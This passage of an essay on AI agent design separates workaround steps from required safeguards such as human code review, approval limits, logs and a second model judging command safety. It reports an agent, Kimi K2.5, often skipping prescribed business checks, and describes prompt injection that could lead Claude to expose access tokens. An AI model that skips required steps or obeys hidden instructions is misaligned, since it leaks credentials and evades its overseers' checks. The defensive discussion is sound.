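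Human review of Stripe's code is another mixed case. Reviewers catch mistakes, and better models may make fewer of them. Review also gives Stripe a person who is accountable for changes to a payment system, which the company may want however good the code becomes.

A better model can even make a stricter boundary necessary. In Anthropic's early design for Managed Agents, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the access tokens for other systems, so malicious instructions hidden in something Claude read could have led it to expose the tokens. Anthropic moved the tokens out of reach of Claude's code rather than rely on limiting what each one permits. It points out that such limits work only if Claude can't do much with a limited token, which becomes less safe to assume as Claude grows more capable.

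Anthropic generally advises developers to keep asking "what can I stop doing?" This works well for compensating steps, but a company that applied it to required steps could remove a legal safeguard because the agent's scores stayed high without it. Anthropic does allow for such safeguards, and suggests having users confirm actions that are hard to reverse and giving sensitive actions their own tools so that the harness can block or log them. It also wants developers to reconsider these boundaries over time. In one mode of Claude Code, a second Claude model judges whether a command is safe. Anthropic recommends this mode only for tasks where users trust the general direction of the work.

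A company can test a compensating step by removing it, running the new model on many past cases, and checking whether the results get worse. Vercel did something like this, but with only five cases. The same test can't justify removing a required step, because an agent can reach the right answer without it, as Kimi K2.5 often did when it skipped the prescribed checks on businesses. The company needs a log showing whether required steps took place. It may still decide to change a required step. After a year of sound proposals from its agent, the shop might raise the approval limit from $200 to $500, but its managers would have to make that decision and accept the risk.

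A team may not know which steps in a long prompt are legal requirements and which are workarounds. The instruction "check the order date first" looks the same whether it came from a lawyer or from an engineer working around a fault in a 2024 model. If the team records the reason for each step when adding it, someone can later remove the workaround and keep the legal requirement.
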